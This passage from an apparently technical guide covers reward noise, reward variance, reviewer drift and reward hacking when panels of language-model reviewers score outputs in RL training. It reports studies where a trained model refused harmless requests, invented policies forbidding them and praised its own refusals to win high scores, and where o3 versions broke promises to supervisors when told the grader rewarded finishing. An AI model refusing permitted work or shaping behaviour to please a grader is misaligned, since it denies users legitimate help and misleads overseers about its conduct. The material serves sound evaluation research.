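Noise can also reverse the direction of an update. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses a group of answers whose rewards have independent, normally distributed errors of typical size $\sigma_\xi$. If an answer is truly better than the group's average by $\Delta$, its advantage has the correct sign with probability

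$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma_\xi\sqrt{1 - 1/G}}\right)$$

If an answer is truly half a point better than the average of its group of eight, and a reviewer's typical error is one point, the reviewer will score that answer below the group's average 30 percent of the time. Averaging the scores of three reviewers with independent errors lowers this to 18 percent, but it would not reduce errors that all three share.

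Several experiments suggest leaving out the division when rewards are noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better results without it when a reward model gave finely graded scores, but little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. In *AlphaBet* (2026), forecasting agents trained with the division gave probabilities that were too extreme, although they picked the correct outcome about as often as agents trained without it. Those rewards came from a scoring formula for forecasts, so noisy reviewers did not cause the problem.

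With panel labels, subtracting the mean without dividing is therefore a sensible default. The developer can also divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* also tried successfully. That study still found that dividing by each group's own standard deviation helped a smaller model, so a short trial of both is worthwhile. The developer can also skip any group whose labels differ by less than the labels from repeated calls on the same input.

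### Why a flat reward slows training

Without the division, a reviewer that gives the answers nearly the same reward produces tiny updates. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that this slows training even when the reviewer ranks every answer correctly. The paper measures the spread by the *reward variance*, which is the variance of the rewards across the answers that the model is likely to write for one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two such answers.

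Their theorem says that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\left(\text{average reward variance at the start}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. The proof shows that low variance makes the training objective nearly flat, and that its slope cannot steepen quickly during training. The limit applies to both the reward used in training and true quality.

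To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models. They used a separate, strong reward model to represent true quality. They also made a compressed version of it, with the same rankings but scores closer together. The table shows four of the seven rewards on a common scale.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
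| Trained only on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True quality | 0.256 | 100% |
| True quality, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect rewards worked better than training on true quality. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. Accuracy mattered more later, because gains from an imperfect reward stopped sooner and could turn into losses.

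Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model depended on which model was being trained. A panel may therefore separate one model's answers well but give another's nearly identical scores. They suggest that combining reward models lowers this risk, since one reward model may separate answers that another scores alike.

Later work extends the theory. With right-or-wrong rewards, *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the size of a GRPO update is at most a constant times the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives an exact version, in which a group with four right and four wrong answers counts for more than one with seven right and one wrong. *MMR1* (2025) uses a related theorem to favour prompts with varied rewards. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes adjusting the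 rewards to make them vary more.

More variance helps only if the differences are real, and those in Reviewer C's scores were mostly noise. Magnifying small differences can also do harm. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) argues that common image reward models give nearly equal scores to all the pictures made from one prompt. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation then makes the image model optimize for trivial gains, so its scores rise while the pictures get worse. The within-prompt test described earlier should therefore be run before training.

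### What trained models learn to exploit

A model in training can raise its reward by writing better answers or by finding answers that the reviewer overrates. Liu and colleagues designed their March 2026 study to show which of these happens:

1. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers treated it as the "gold standard".
2. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce about 164,000 of these scores. Some gave a score at once, and others reasoned first, mostly after learning from the large model's own reasoning.
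3. Each small reviewer supplied the rewards for GRPO training of other models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The reward was the probability-weighted mean score, and each group had eight answers.
4. The large model scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Nearly all the trained models eventually got close to the maximum reward from their own reviewer. The large model's scores were very different:

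| Reviewer that supplied the rewards | Agreement with the large model beforehand | Large model's scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 0.90 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, not taught the large model's reasoning | 0.86 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, taught the large model's reasoning | 0.86 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, taught the large model's reasoning | 0.89 | Rose |

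A reviewer's agreement on ordinary answers did not predict whether models would learn to exploit it. The 14B reviewer with rubrics had the highest agreement of the five, and models still learned to exploit it. Larger reviewers without reasoning delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving far from the starting model did not prevent it either. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) likewise found that, within a model family, weaker reviewers tended to be exploited faster.

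The large model was fooled too, so the last two rows only look like successes. The researchers read 100 outputs from a Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning reviewer and found the same trick throughout. The Llama model refused a harmless request, invented a policy that forbade it, and added a note praising its own refusal. Rewriting the large model's instructions to warn against this pattern did not help.

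The trick also worked on a newer version of the Arena-Hard benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the reviewer. On its creative writing questions, the trained Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time and ranked above several much stronger models. Two other trained models did not do as well there.

A second, stronger model revealed the exploitation of the reviewers without reasoning, because its scores fell while the training reward rose. Exploitation of the reasoning reviewers was apparent only from reading the outputs. Each run in Liu and colleagues' study used a single reviewer, so the results do not show how well a mixed panel would have resisted exploitation. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same company, so their shared weakness is limited evidence about reviewers from other companies.

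Another controlled study, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), found that a reviewer's accuracy on ordinary answers was worse than chance at predicting exploitation, with an AUC of 0.38. Exploitation could be predicted by multiplying how often the model already wrote a given kind of bad answer by how often the reviewer accepted it. The researchers had planted the habits of giving these bad answers in a small model, because they were too rare to study otherwise.

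A panel's average is harder to exploit than a single reviewer's score if the reviewers make different mistakes, but harder search still finds more errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a developer who generates $K$ answers and keeps the one with the highest panel score. For a calibrated panel whose average has normally distributed errors with variance $v$, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality by, on average, at most

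$$\sqrt{2v \ln K}$$

With a typical panel error of half a point, this limit is about 1.0 point for the best of 8 answers, 1.9 for the best of 1,000 and 2.6 for the best of a million. Adding reviewers lowers $v$ only until the error they share is all that remains, and that error cannot be detected from the panel's own scores.

When a search reacts to earlier scores, the limit applies only if the panel's errors stay as well behaved as they were at the start. Training can break that condition because it moves the model towards whatever the panel overrates. A reviewer that passed every screen on ordinary outputs may therefore still misjudge outputs optimised against it. The developer should repeat the discrimination and leakage tests on outputs from several stages of training, especially the highest-scoring ones.

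### Models that learn to side with the grader

Some models go beyond individual tricks and base their behaviour on what they believe the grader will reward. The *grader* is the automated process that scores the model during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

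The researchers made two copies of each version and trained each copy on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
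|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests about harmless style choices, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users and developers, though this trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The invented documents may have affected behaviour in other ways, since both sets made the early version more honest.

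These graders scored code, so a panel of reviewers may not have the same effect. The result is still a reason to doubt good behaviour that appears only under scoring. Højmark and colleagues note that a model aiming to please its grader can look identical to one that shares its developers' goals whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. A developer should therefore also check outputs from ordinary use, where nothing in the prompt suggests a test.

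### Keeping the panel up to date

Reviewers can change during a project. The five version changes in Sunkavalli's essay audit changed severity by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000. Three made the reviewer harsher and two made it more lenient, so a developer cannot predict the direction. If one member of a three-reviewer panel became 133 points harsher halfway through scoring a data set, every later label would be 44 points too low. This error would remain in a data set for a reward model or filter, but it would cancel in GRPO as long as the same version scored all the answers to a prompt.

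Rescoring a small set of anchor items on a schedule catches most such changes. With 20 essays, this method detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86 percent of the time, with false alarms about 5 percent of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points, needed about 100 essays because it is hard to distinguish from noise with only 20. If the differences between two versions' scores for the same essay have a standard deviation of 100 points, their average over 20 essays has a standard error of 22 points. Tracking severity worked better than tracking agreement with human scores, which detected the 133-point shift only 77 percent of the time with 20 essays.

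A reviewer can also become unavailable, as happened during the audit when a provider withdrew access to one of the twelve models. A developer who has stored each reviewer's calibrated scores separately can recompute the labels without that reviewer.

An unchanged reviewer can become outdated when the outputs it scores improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained reviewers on pairs of answers from older, weaker models and tested them on pairs from newer, stronger ones. On mathematics problems, all nine combinations of reviewer and training method lost accuracy, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Reviewers that rely only on a prompt may be affected differently, but they also need to be tested on newer outputs.

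The developer should rescreen the panel in these cases:

- A provider changes a model version, or the developer changes a prompt, rubric or scale.
- A different model, or a much later stage of the same one, starts producing the outputs.
- The items change in subject, language or length.
- The panel's scores keep rising but human ratings do not.

The last case requires a human check that isn't used to choose, calibrate or train anything. People can regularly compare the current model's answers with those of an earlier version, without knowing which is which. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error on the win rate is about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to notice a clear decline. The same people should also read some of the highest-scoring outputs in full and report anything odd, since that is how Liu and colleagues found the invented policies. If they find an exploit, the developer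 should return to a version from before it appeared and add examples of it to the probe items. The developer then needs to replace any human ratings used to repair the panel with new ones.
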